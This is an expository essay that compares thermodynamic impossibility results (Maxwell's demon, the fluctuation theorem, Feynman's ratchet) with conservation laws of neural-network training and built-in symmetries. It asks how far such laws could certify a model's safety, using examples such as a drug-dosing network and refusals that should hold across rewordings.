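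Bennett's solution to Maxwell's demon is still disputed. Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, says that Bennett ignores thermal jostling when he treats some operations as free, though jostling can undo any step at the molecular scale. Making a step 1,000 times as likely to finish as to slip back requires creating entropy of $k \ln 1000$, about ten times Landauer's figure for one bit, whether or not the step erases anything. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, also criticizes Bennett's solution and argues that quantum uncertainty defeats the demon.

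Earman and Norton seem to be right about the logic. Short and colleagues' proof is useful for showing where a demon must produce entropy if the second law holds, but it cannot be a reason to believe the law.

### How rare the exceptions are

In 1993 Denis Evans and colleagues published the first version of a result, the fluctuation theorem, that gives the odds of an entropy decrease. Let $A$ be an amount of entropy in units of $k$. Then, for a system that starts in equilibrium and is disturbed in a known way,

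$$\frac{P(-A)}{P(+A)} = e^{-A}.$$

An entropy decrease of one unit is 37% as likely as an increase of one unit. For ten units the ratio is about 1 in 22,000. The supposed 60% engine and its reversed partner would turn 100 joules of heat at 300 K into work, decreasing entropy by $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ units. The ratio is then $e^{-2.4 \times 10^{22}}$, a decimal point followed by about ten thousand billion billion zeros. "Never" in the second law therefore means that exceptions have a probability above zero, but a negligible one at the scale of an engine.

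Violations of the second law are easy to see at a small enough scale. In *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics*, Wang, Sevick and colleagues (2002) used a focused laser beam to hold a latex bead, 6.3 micrometres across, in water. The beam acts as a trap, pulling on the bead like a weak spring. They then moved the bead's surroundings so that the trap dragged it through the water. Slides by Carberry, who worked on the follow-up experiments, give 540 runs of ten seconds each. Usually the bead lags behind the trap, and the work of pulling it ends up as heat in the water. Sometimes the water molecules knock it ahead, and heat from the water briefly becomes work. The group added up the work along each path and divided by $kT$ to get the entropy produced.

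Some paths had a negative total. *Small systems defy second law*, in Physics World, reports that this happened over intervals of about a tenth of a second, became less common as the intervals approached two seconds, and did not happen beyond that. The group's later paper, *Experimental study of the fluctuation theorem in a nonequilibrium steady state* (Wang, Reid and colleagues, 2005), puts the limit at two to three seconds.

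The 2002 experiment confirmed only a summed form of the theorem, which compares all the negative paths with all the positive ones. Carberry, Reid and colleagues (2004), in *Fluctuations and Irreversibility*, tested the equation itself by suddenly tightening a trap around a bead and recording 3,300 paths. They plotted the logarithm of the ratio $P(+A)/P(-A)$ against $A$, which should give a line of slope 1. The measured slope was $0.98 \pm 0.04$.

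Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan (2002), in *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"*, objected to the word "violations". They take the second law to be about average entropy production. Every decrease in entropy is less likely than an equal increase, so the average must be positive and the data support the law. The dispute is mostly over wording, but the average is what matters to an inventor. To exploit the runs in which entropy falls, he would have to act as a Maxwell's demon and separate them from the rest.

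### Feynman's ratchet

Bennett remarks that a curious person who hears about the demon will not be satisfied with "It can't work because that would violate the Second Law". The best-known worked example is a ratchet that Marian Smoluchowski considered in 1912 and Richard Feynman analysed in a 1962 lecture. Gas molecules knock a tiny paddle wheel at random in both directions. Its axle carries a toothed wheel with a pawl, a sprung catch that lets the teeth pass only one way. If everything is at one temperature, the second law rules out the wheel gradually turning forward and lifting a weight, although the pawl seems to ensure that it would. The law alone doesn't show which part fails.

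The fault is in the pawl. It has to be light enough for a molecular collision to lift it, so its own thermal motion sometimes lifts it too, and then the wheel can slip back. Let $\varepsilon$ be the energy needed to raise the pawl over a tooth, and $W$ the work of lifting the weight by one tooth. If the gas is at $T_1$ and the pawl at $T_2$, the chances of a forward and a backward step are roughly proportional to

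$$e^{-(\varepsilon + W)/kT_1} \quad \text{and} \quad e^{-\varepsilon/kT_2}.$$

If the gas and the pawl are at the same temperature and no weight is attached, forward and backward steps are equally likely, so the wheel turns back and forth at random. Attaching a weight makes backward steps more likely, so the weight sinks. The ratchet can lift the weight only if the pawl is colder than the gas, which makes it an ordinary heat engine. Setting the forward and backward rates equal gives an efficiency of $W/(\varepsilon + W) = 1 - T_2/T_1$, which is Carnot's limit.

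That last step overestimated the ratchet's efficiency. In 1996 Juan Parrondo and Pep Español pointed out that the axle itself carries heat from the gas to the pawl, so a real ratchet would fall short of Carnot's limit. Their correction changed Feynman's account of the mechanism but not the conclusion from the second law.

The law does have a microscopic premise, though, and Norton uses it to argue against the demon without appealing to information. Each possible state of the gas and demon together is a point in a space with a coordinate for every position and momentum. In ordinary mechanics, a region of such points can change shape over time, but its volume stays the same (Liouville's theorem). A working demon would have to bring nearly all the gas's possible starting states into the far smaller region where the molecules are sorted, while itself ending up roughly as it began. This is impossible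 because the starting states take up too much volume to fit in that region.

Maxwell's demons become possible if the laws of motion do not preserve phase-space volume. Earman and Norton describe a 1993 model by P. A. Skordos in which discs move under invented laws that conserve energy and are reversible in time but do not preserve this volume. A simple membrane then collects the discs on one side, and the difference in density could drive a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. So physicists can ignore an engine's design only because every possible part of it obeys volume-preserving mechanics.

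### Features to look for in a network

These cases suggest four things to check in any proposed law for neural networks:

- **Coverage.** Parity failed in the one area without evidence. A law for networks should come with a proof for every setting of the weights and every input in its scope, or with evidence from the kind of case where someone means to use it.
- **A measurable shortfall.** Ellis and Wooster could say how much energy was missing, which gave Pauli something definite to explain. A breach of a network law should likewise show up as a number that is too high or too low.
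- **A shared premise about the parts.** Volume preservation holds for gears and molecules alike, so nobody has to check it again for each engine. In a network, the fixed operations of the architecture or the rule for updating weights might play this role, since engineers know both exactly.
- **Exceptions that are rare and hard to select.** The fluctuation theorem gives the odds of an exception, and a demon gains nothing by hunting for them. People do hunt for the inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, and once they find one they can use it again at almost no cost.

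## Quantities that stay constant while a network is trained

Researchers have found many conservation laws in the rule for updating a network's weights. These laws hold exactly only under gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the weights change continuously in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Real training changes the weights in steps of a finite size $\eta$.

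### The constant of a single neuron

The smallest example has one input $x$, one hidden neuron and two weights:

$$f(x) = u \cdot \max(0, vx).$$

Let $L$ be the error on one training example, and let $e$ be the rate at which $L$ changes with the output. When $vx$ is positive, $f = uvx$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = e\,vx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = e\,ux.$$

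When $vx$ is negative, both slopes are zero. Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate of minus its slope, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(u^2 - v^2\right) = -2u\,(e\,vx) + 2v\,(e\,ux) = 0.$$

The two terms cancel for any $x$ and $e$, so the target and the way of measuring error make no difference. With many examples, the slopes are averages over the examples, and the terms cancel for each one, so $u^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value on any data.

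$u^2 - v^2$ stays constant because of a symmetry. Multiplying $v$ by any positive number and dividing $u$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every input. The error is then unchanged too, so the direction in which it falls fastest is at right angles to the direction of rescaling. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives a family of conservation laws from this right angle. In the example, the direction of rescaling is also the direction in which $u^2 - v^2$ changes fastest, so moving at right angles to it leaves $u^2 - v^2$ unchanged.

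Andrew Saxe and colleagues found constants of this kind in 2013 for networks without ReLU. Simon Du, Wei Hu and Jason Lee extended them to ReLU networks in 2018. In 2021 Daniel Kunin, Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues linked them to symmetries, by analogy with Noether's theorem, and Tanaka and Kunin developed the analogy further in a second paper.

The analogy is imperfect because a network's symmetries don't always yield conservation laws. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) describes a small network with four independent continuous symmetries but only three conservation laws. The symmetry without a law is a rotation of the weights. A symmetry yields a law only if its direction is everywhere the slope of a single function. A rotation can't meet this condition because it returns to its starting point, and no function can keep rising around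 a closed loop. Gravity that pulled down harder on one side than the other would fail to conserve energy for the same reason.

### A behavior that training cannot produce

Suppose training starts from $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, so the constant $u^2 - v^2$ is 3. Then $u^2 = 3 + v^2$ is always at least 3, and $u$ can never get closer to zero than about 1.73. Since $u$ would have to pass through zero to become negative, it stays positive. The network therefore never gives a negative output, whatever the input or training data.

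This holds even when the training data have negative targets. If the only example is $x = 1$ with a target of −10, gradient flow lowers $v$ to zero and $u$ to 1.73. The output is then zero, which is as close to −10 as this network can get, and training stops. We can know this without tracking the weights during training, much as Dowell could reject Tibbs's generator without studying the motor.

The constant alone does not rule out negative outputs. The weights $u = -1.82$ and $v = 0.55$ also have $u^2 - v^2 = 3$, and they turn an input of 1 into an output of −1. But the curve $u^2 - v^2 = 3$ has two branches, one with $u$ positive and one with $u$ negative, and no continuous path along the curve connects them. The claim must also be limited to the training run, since anyone with access to the weights can change $u$ from 2 to −2 by hand.

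A discrete step can jump the gap. Take the same example, with half the squared difference between output and target as the error and a step size of 0.2. The output is 2, which is 12 too high, so the slopes are 12 for $u$ and 24 for $v$. One step gives

$$u = 2 - 0.2 \times 12 = -0.4, \qquad v = 1 - 0.2 \times 24 = -3.8.$$

The supposedly constant quantity has changed from 3 to −14.28. The output is now zero on the training example, but at $x = -1$, an input not used in training, it is $-0.4 \times 3.8 = -1.52$.

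A step of 0.2 is large for this problem. With steps of 0.01, training stops after five steps at $u \approx 1.68$ and $v \approx -0.01$, and $u^2 - v^2$ has fallen only to 2.82. For an input of 1, a step with error $r$ multiplies $u^2 - v^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$. As long as $\eta |r|$ stays below 1, $u^2 - v^2$ stays positive and $u$ keeps its sign. In the bad step, $\eta |r|$ was 2.4. The exclusion can therefore be repaired for discrete training only if someone can guarantee a limit on the errors, which requires knowledge of the data that the original claim did not need.

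### Which networks have such laws

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, define a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow from every starting point and on every dataset. They prove that their list of laws is complete for several common parts of a network, meaning that any other law is, at least locally, a function of those listed.

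In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each hidden neuron has one conserved quantity, the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. The constant $u^2 - v^2$ is the simplest case.

The other main part of a language model is the attention layer, which lets each token draw on the others. It has four tables of weights. $Q$ and $K$ determine how strongly one token draws on another, and $V$ and $O$ determine what it takes from it. The output depends on $Q$ and $K$ only through the product $Q^\top K$, so stretching one and shrinking the other to match changes nothing. The same goes for $V$ and $O$. The complete list of laws for a single attention layer is that

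$$QQ^\top - KK^\top \quad \text{and} \quad VV^\top - OO^\top$$

stay constant.

Large networks usually use residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input instead of passing on only the output. The added input does not depend on the block's weights, so the block has the same conservation laws with or without it. Marcotte and colleagues also prove that, in a deep network of such blocks, the laws that involve only one block's weights are exactly the laws of that block on its own. Their analysis leaves out normalization layers, which rescale activations between blocks in nearly all language models, and only partly covers layers with several attention heads working in parallel.

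*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) completed the list of conserved quantities for attention with several heads and extended it to newer designs. These include GELU and SiLU, which are smooth replacements for ReLU, and SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of incoming signals together. They also include rotary encoding, which gives an attention layer the distance between two tokens, and mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks.

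| Part of the network | What stays constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|
| ReLU layer | One number per neuron |
| GELU or SiLU layer | Nothing |
| SwiGLU layer | One number per neuron, from the outgoing weights and one of the two incoming sets |
| Attention head | $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ and $VV^\top - OO^\top$ |
| Attention head with rotary encoding | One number per pair of internal dimensions for $Q$ and $K$, and all of $VV^\top - OO^\top$ |
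| Mixture of SwiGLU experts | Each expert's own constants, and the sum of the experts' routing weights |

Replacing ReLU with the very similar GELU removes the conservation law altogether, whereas Carnot's limit holds whether an engine uses steam, air or alcohol. Rotary encoding, which many leading models use, removes most of the conserved quantities but not all. In a head with 128 internal dimensions, $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ gives 8,256 independent conserved quantities, and rotary encoding reduces this to 64. If each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, $Q$ and $K$ together have about a million weights, so even 8,256 conserved quantities constrain less than one percent of their degrees of freedom.

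### What practical training does to the laws

In a discrete step, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, as they do in gradient flow, but the terms proportional to $\eta^2$ remain, so the quantity drifts. Marcotte and colleagues prove that the average drift after $k$ steps is at most a constant times $\eta^2 k$. When they trained an image-recognition network for 50 steps, ten times at each of several step sizes, the drift grew as predicted. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in vision models and in language models built on the Qwen-3 design.

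These results support the laws as an approximation, but the bound grows with every step, and 50 steps is a tiny fraction of a normal training run. The proof also assumes a limit on the size of the slopes, which Marcotte and colleagues say does not hold for deep networks in general. Shrinking the step size fast enough keeps the total drift bounded, but it also makes learning slower and slower.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, notes that engineers routinely train networks at or beyond the step size at which the weights begin to oscillate around a solution instead of settling. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, show that in a two-weight network without ReLU, $u^2 - v^2$ moves towards zero during this oscillation and stops changing when the oscillation ends. The step size also limits which solutions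 training can settle at. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a target of 1 for the product $uv$, training can't settle stably at a solution where $|u^2 - v^2|$ is larger than about 9.8.

Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, found that drift grew as the step size to the power 1.16 over a ten-thousandfold range of step sizes. At still larger steps, this regularity can disappear. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove for a simple class of models that, near the largest step size that still converges, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can make the final imbalance between $u$ and $v$ arbitrarily large.

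Weight decay, a common addition that steadily shrinks all weights, does less harm. At a decay rate $\lambda$, the constant 3 becomes $3e^{-2\lambda t}$ after time $t$, which is always positive, so $u$ still cannot change sign under gradient flow.

The choice of optimizer matters more. Developers often train language models with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size based on its recent slopes. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version in which every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set only by the sign of its slope. In numerical calculations for two-layer networks without ReLU and for attention layers, they found no conserved quantities except in a network with just two weights, where $|u| - |v|$ stays constant. Adding a second input removes that one as well.

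*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that when copies of a transformer start with different but equivalent weights for the same attention layer, they remain indistinguishable under gradient descent. Adam does not treat equivalent weights alike, and in tests on images with many wavelengths it reached substantially different solutions from gradient descent. So the laws in the table do not cover the way most large models are trained.

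### Why a law for every dataset cannot tell two models apart

If a developer avoided Adam and took very small steps, the laws would hold closely. They would still be of little use for certifying a model, because they are defined to hold for every dataset.

Suppose the one-neuron network takes a patient's weight in kilograms and outputs a drug dose in milligrams. Two copies start from $u = 2$ and $v = 1$. One is trained on records with the correct dose, 1 milligram per kilogram, and ends at $u = 1.82$ and $v = 0.55$. The other is trained on falsified records with a hundredfold overdose and ends at $u = 10.08$ and $v = 9.93$. The value of $u^2 - v^2$ is 3 in both copies.

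The argument works for any network:

1. A conservation law keeps its starting value on every dataset.
2. Two copies of a network start from the same weights. One trains on harmless data, and the other on data that make it dangerous.
3. Every conserved quantity then has the same value in both finished models.
4. A test that uses only conserved quantities must therefore pass both models or fail both.

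Marcotte and colleagues chose this definition because they wanted universal laws, and Tran and colleagues defend the requirement as a way to isolate the effects of the architecture and the optimizer. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) adopts it to find laws that follow from the type of model and not from one particular dataset. The requirement is sensible for studying training in general, but it excludes information about what a particular model learned from its data, which is what a safety researcher wants to know.

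A law that held only for some datasets could avoid the problem. For example, if one of a network's inputs is zero in every training example, the weights attached to that input never change under gradient flow. They would change if the input were nonzero in the data, so they can differ between two models. But to use this law, someone must first establish that the input is zero in every training example.

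The constants are also poor evidence that training went as claimed. After the bad step above, the network had $u = -0.4$ and $v = -3.8$, and could give negative outputs. Rescaling these weights to $u = -1.91$ and $v = -0.80$ brings $u^2 - v^2$ back to 3 without changing the output for any input. A calorimeter showed the missing energy in beta decay, but anyone who can edit a network's weights can remove the discrepancy this way.

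### Functions that training cannot reach

One could reply that energy conservation does not separate good machines from bad ones either. It rules out certain events for all machines, and a law of training might likewise rule out some behavior for every dataset. Step 2 of the argument would then fail, because no data could make the second copy dangerous in that way. The one-neuron network is an example, since no training data can make it output a negative number.

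Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, extend that case to a whole layer of ReLU neurons feeding a single output. If a neuron's outgoing weight is larger in magnitude than the square root of the sum of its squared incoming weights, gradient flow cannot change the outgoing weight's sign. They trained a network with two hidden neurons on 8,000 examples of the function $-(x_1 + x_2)$, using small steps. The network failed to learn the function when both outgoing weights started positive and could not change sign. When one neuron had larger incoming weights instead, its outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the function.

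A later paper, *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026), covers ReLU networks with any arrangement of forward connections. It concludes that some functions can become unreachable from the start, "regardless of the chosen loss function or dataset". This is an impossibility claim in the full sense, and it requires no knowledge of what the neurons represent.

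This obstruction applies to few networks, however. It can arise only at a neuron with a single incoming or a single outgoing connection. A fully connected network with more than one neuron in every hidden layer has such neurons only if it has a single input or, like a yes-or-no classifier, a single output. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. Even with a single output, Nurisso and colleagues find that stuck neurons are very unlikely under the usual random starting weights when the network has many inputs and many hidden neurons. They also prove that weights with any given values of the constants can represent every function the network is capable of, so the constants can keep training from reaching a function only when they split the possible weights into separate pieces.

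A developer could deliberately choose starting weights that create such a split. This would be a reasonable precaution for the dosing network, since a negative dose makes no sense and no accurate dataset would include one. But an overdose requires no change of sign, so the same conservation law does not prevent the network from learning to recommend one.

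## Symmetries built into a network's architecture

An engineer can build a symmetry into a network's architecture so that the network responds in a fixed way when someone rotates, shifts or reorders its input. This symmetry holds for every setting of the weights. It gives a firmer guarantee than the conservation laws of training, which come from symmetries under changes to the weights.

### Groups, orbits and equivariance

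A set of transformations is a group if it includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the combined effect of any two of them. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Without the 270-degree rotation, the set would not be a group, because rotating by 90 degrees and then by 180 gives a rotation of 270.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Under quarter turns, a photograph of a face has an orbit of four images. A capital H has an orbit of two, since it looks the same upside down, and a plus sign has an orbit of one.

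Write $g \cdot x$ for the result of applying the transformation $g$ to the input $x$. A network $f$ is invariant if $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$, and equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every $g$ in the group and every $x$. A network that reports whether a microscope slide contains a tumour should be invariant under quarter turns. One that draws the tumour's outline should be equivariant, because the outline ought to turn with the slide.

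A two-by-two image is enough to show how this works. List its pixels clockwise from the top left as $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$. A clockwise quarter turn moves every value one place along, giving $(x_4, x_1, x_2, x_3)$. Now take a layer that computes

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a x_i + b x_{i-1} + c x_{i-2} + d x_{i-3}),$$

counting positions around the circle, so that the pixel before $x_1$ is $x_4$. An ordinary layer of this size would have 16 weights in its table. This one has four, because every corner uses the same $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

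With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and the other two weights at zero, the image $(3, 1, 0, 2)$ gives $(4, 0, 0, 4)$. The turned image $(2, 3, 1, 0)$ gives $(4, 4, 0, 0)$, which is the first output after a quarter turn. The second output would still be the first one turned for any values of the four weights. If a final step adds up the four numbers in the output, the total is 8 for both images, so the network as a whole is invariant.

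### Why training cannot remove the symmetry

Stacking equivariant layers keeps the property. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both equivariant, then

$$f_2(f_1(g \cdot x)) = f_2(g \cdot f_1(x)) = g \cdot f_2(f_1(x)),$$

and the same step works for a third layer or a hundredth. The proof makes no use of the weights. Training can move $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ anywhere it likes, on any data and with any optimizer, and the network stays equivariant.

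*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) confirms this in practice. Built-in symmetry survived training to within rounding error, whichever optimizer was used. An ordinary table of weights that started out symmetric lost its symmetry under both gradient descent and Adam, drifting about 2.9 times as far under Adam.

The proof requires every layer to be equivariant, and standard layers often are not. ReLU is equivariant in the two-by-two image because a turn only moves values between positions. But in a network for molecules, activations may be the coordinates of arrows in space, and a rotation changes the coordinates themselves. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the arrow $(1, 1)$ as a counterexample. ReLU leaves it unchanged, and a half turn then gives $(-1, -1)$. If the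 half turn comes first, ReLU turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$. Designers avoid this problem by stretching or shrinking the whole arrow by a factor that does not depend on its direction.

### What an equivariant network cannot do

These definitions lead to a true impossibility claim, which is that an equivariant network's output is at least as symmetric as its input. Suppose a transformation $g$ leaves the input unchanged, so that $g \cdot x = x$. Then

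$$g \cdot f(x) = f(g \cdot x) = f(x),$$

and $g$ leaves the output unchanged too.

Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, trained one rotation-equivariant network to move the corners of a rectangle into a square, and another to move the corners of a square into a rectangle. The first network learned its task quickly, but the second never did, however long it was trained. A quarter turn leaves a square unchanged but not a rectangle, so the theorem rules out a rectangle as the second network's output. At each corner, that network instead predicted two equally strong destinations, one for a rectangle lying along the $x$ axis and one for a rectangle along the $y$ axis.

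Smidt and colleagues then gave the network an extra input and let training adjust it along with the weights. Training gave this input values that distinguish the $x$ direction from the $y$ direction, which allowed the network to produce the rectangle. Such an input is like the hidden drive in Orffyreus's wheel, so someone has to check that no asymmetry enters from outside the system.

The restriction can be a drawback. Networks called machine-learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, replacing much slower quantum calculations. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) used one to search for stable arrangements of titanium atoms. One cubic arrangement is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, but it is so symmetric that an equivariant model has to predict zero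 force on every atom. That prediction is correct, but it leaves the search stuck there. A model without the built-in symmetry makes small errors in the forces, which move the atoms out of the unstable arrangement and let the search continue.

### The group-invariance theorem

A much older result shows how symmetry can limit what a network computes. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied an early type of neural network. A perceptron computes a set of yes-or-no features of a black-and-white image, multiplies each by a weight, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights.

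Minsky and Papert's group-invariance theorem covers tasks whose correct answer stays the same under a finite group of transformations, provided the group turns every available feature into another available one. If any weights solve such a task, then some solution gives equal weights to all features that the group can turn into one another. The proof starts with weights that work. Because they give the right answer for every transformed version of an image, the average of the weighted totals over all versions also falls on the right side of the threshold. In that average, related features have the same weight.

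Now suppose the task is to decide whether an image of $n$ pixels has an odd number of black ones, using features that each look at no more than $k$ pixels. Any such feature is a combination of simpler ones, which ask whether all the pixels in some small set are black. The order of the pixels makes no difference to the answer, so by the theorem all sets of size $j$ can share one weight $\beta_j$. An image with $m$ black pixels contains $\binom{m}{j}$ all-black sets of size $j$, and the total is

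$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \beta_j \binom{m}{j}.$$

This total is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. The right answer flips each time $m$ goes up by one, so the total has to cross the threshold $n$ times between $m = 0$ and $m = n$. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times, so at least one feature must depend on the whole image, regardless of the training method.

The theorem covers machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with several layers can combine pixels two at a time and pass the results on, so it solves the same task without any neuron that takes the whole image as input. As with Carnot's limit, which does not apply to fuel cells, the proof is sound but applies only to a narrow class of machines.

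### One test for a whole orbit

If a network's output is invariant under a set of symmetries, testing one input also tests every version of it that those symmetries produce. One test covers 4 images if the symmetries are quarter turns, and $n!$ inputs if the network ignores the order of $n$ items. For ten items, that is 3,628,800 orderings.

This reduces the testing needed, but the reduction is small compared with the number of possible inputs. If each of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible 100-token prompts contained ten items whose order made no difference, a tester would still have about $10^{463}$ separate cases to check.

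Anyone can give a finished network this property without changing or understanding it, by averaging its output over the group:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(g \cdot x),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations. Replacing $x$ with a transformed version only shuffles the terms of the sum, so $F$ is invariant whatever $f$ does. The drawback is the cost. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, note that making a language model indifferent to the order of $k$ answer options by voting over all orderings takes $k!$ runs, or 120 for a question with five options.

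### Where the exact guarantee leaks

The proof is about ideal mathematical operations, and real networks depart from them in several ways.

A quarter turn moves each pixel of a square image exactly onto another, but a 10-degree turn does not. Applying ReLU pixel by pixel also creates detail too fine for the grid, which then shows up as a false coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) identifies aliasing as the main way networks lose equivariance to continuous transformations, including networks designed to have it.

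Shifting a photograph right pushes a column of pixels out of the frame, and shifting it back does not restore them. Shifts of a finite image therefore do not form a group, and the guarantee weakens near the edges.

**Rounding.** Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. With four significant digits, $1000 + 0.4 + 0.4$ is 1000 when added from left to right and 1001 when added from right to left. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a difference like this can change the model's answer. Egressy and Stühmer have to run their order-independent models at higher numerical precision for this reason.

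A program might not correctly implement the architecture that the proof describes. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 trained potentials against identities that the true physics satisfies exactly. One model, M3GNet, should by design give the same predictions for a crystal however it is described, but it scored only 0.29 out of 1 on that test. They suspect an error in the code that lists each atom's neighbours.

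Their results also show that these guarantees cover only the symmetries the architecture enforces. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 for rotations but 0.04 on a test of mirror symmetry, which its architecture does not enforce. As physicists found with parity, evidence for one symmetry was not evidence for another.

### Built-in and learned symmetry at scale

Developers can let a network learn a symmetry instead of building it in, usually by adding transformed copies of the training examples, which is called data augmentation. This is feasible only for some symmetry groups. Bigi and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings would cover the sphere finely enough. But thirty neighbouring atoms can be listed in $30!$ orders, or about $10^{32}$, so nearly all modern potentials are built to give the same result whatever the order. Even for rotations, *Efficient Machine Learning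 Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that the error from random copies shrinks only with the square root of their number, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many copies.

Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry makes large models more accurate. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict how solid objects move and collide. At every computing budget they tried, the equivariant version had about half the error of the ordinary one. Its advantage was larger when data was scarce, but augmentation removed this extra advantage when training ran for long enough. However, they measured computing budgets in idealized operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time.

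Google DeepMind removed a built-in symmetry from AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes how AlphaFold 2 placed atoms with a rotation-equivariant module. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, the developers of AlphaFold 3 found that they did not need this symmetry in the architecture and left it out for simplicity. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* explains that they used random rotations and shifts of the input instead. AlphaFold 3 was considerably more accurate than many specialized tools, although it also differed from AlphaFold 2 in other ways.

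Recent results have not settled whether networks should have symmetries built in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that a tenfold increase in computing cut the error of an unconstrained potential by about 28% and that of their most strongly equivariant one by about 60%, so the gap widens with scale. Penalizing the unconstrained model for asymmetry did not make its error fall faster as computing increased. But Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a general-purpose transformer to respect rotations and matched leading equivariant models. Bigi and colleagues' unconstrained model, with 730 million weights, also matched the best equivariant ones on a standard materials-discovery benchmark after they averaged its predictions over a grid of rotations. Ngo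 and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained baseline was a fairly basic network, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting and advise against a general rule either way.

For a certificate, building in the symmetry is much more clearly the better choice. In Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests, nearly all the potentials with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 for it, while several that had to learn it scored close to zero, including the family of models that Bigi and colleagues work on. The scoring is severe. A deviation of only 0.005 brings a score below 0.01, and errors of that size may do little harm in a simulation. But the scores are measurements on particular inputs and don't prove anything about other inputs. A safety claim has to cover new inputs, and *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that networks are less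 equivariant on new data than on their training data, whatever their architecture.

### Why a refusal does not carry over to every rewording

A safety researcher would like to show that if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, it also refuses every equivalent request. Invariance under rewording would guarantee this, and she would need to test only one request from each orbit (a set of equivalent requests). This approach faces three obstacles.

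An attention layer, the main component of a language model, is by itself unaffected by the order of the tokens, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Engineers deliberately break this symmetry by giving the model each token's position and letting each token draw only on earlier ones.

Rewordings also don't form a group that anyone knows how to build into a network. Swapping "buy" and "purchase" everywhere is reversible, but it turns "the climber's foot found no purchase" into nonsense. A deeper problem is that a group contains every combination of its members. If every slight rewording counted as equivalent, a chain of them could lead from a question about storing a chemical safely to a question about releasing it in a crowd, and an invariant model would have to answer both the same way. Sorting all sentences into classes with exactly the same meaning, and allowing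 any swap within a class, would give a group, but writing a program to do that sorting would already require solving most of the problem.

Finally, a network with a built-in symmetry can make the same mistake on every equivalent input. A network that recommends drug doses could ignore the order in which a record lists the patient's medicines and still prescribe a hundredfold overdose every time. Like a conservation law of training, the symmetry holds whether the training records were correct or falsified. It can extend the result of a test to other inputs, but someone still has to run the test and judge the answer.

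### Narrow properties that symmetry can guarantee

The best reply is to seek guarantees only for useful properties that involve a simple group, such as indifference to the order of options. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues point out in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) that a model with a slight preference for the first candidate in a list would be unfair to the others. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%. It also cites a 2026 test of four commercial models that found a detectable bias only on questions of medium difficulty. Stronger models may therefore be less biased, but failing to detect a bias doesn't prove that there is none.

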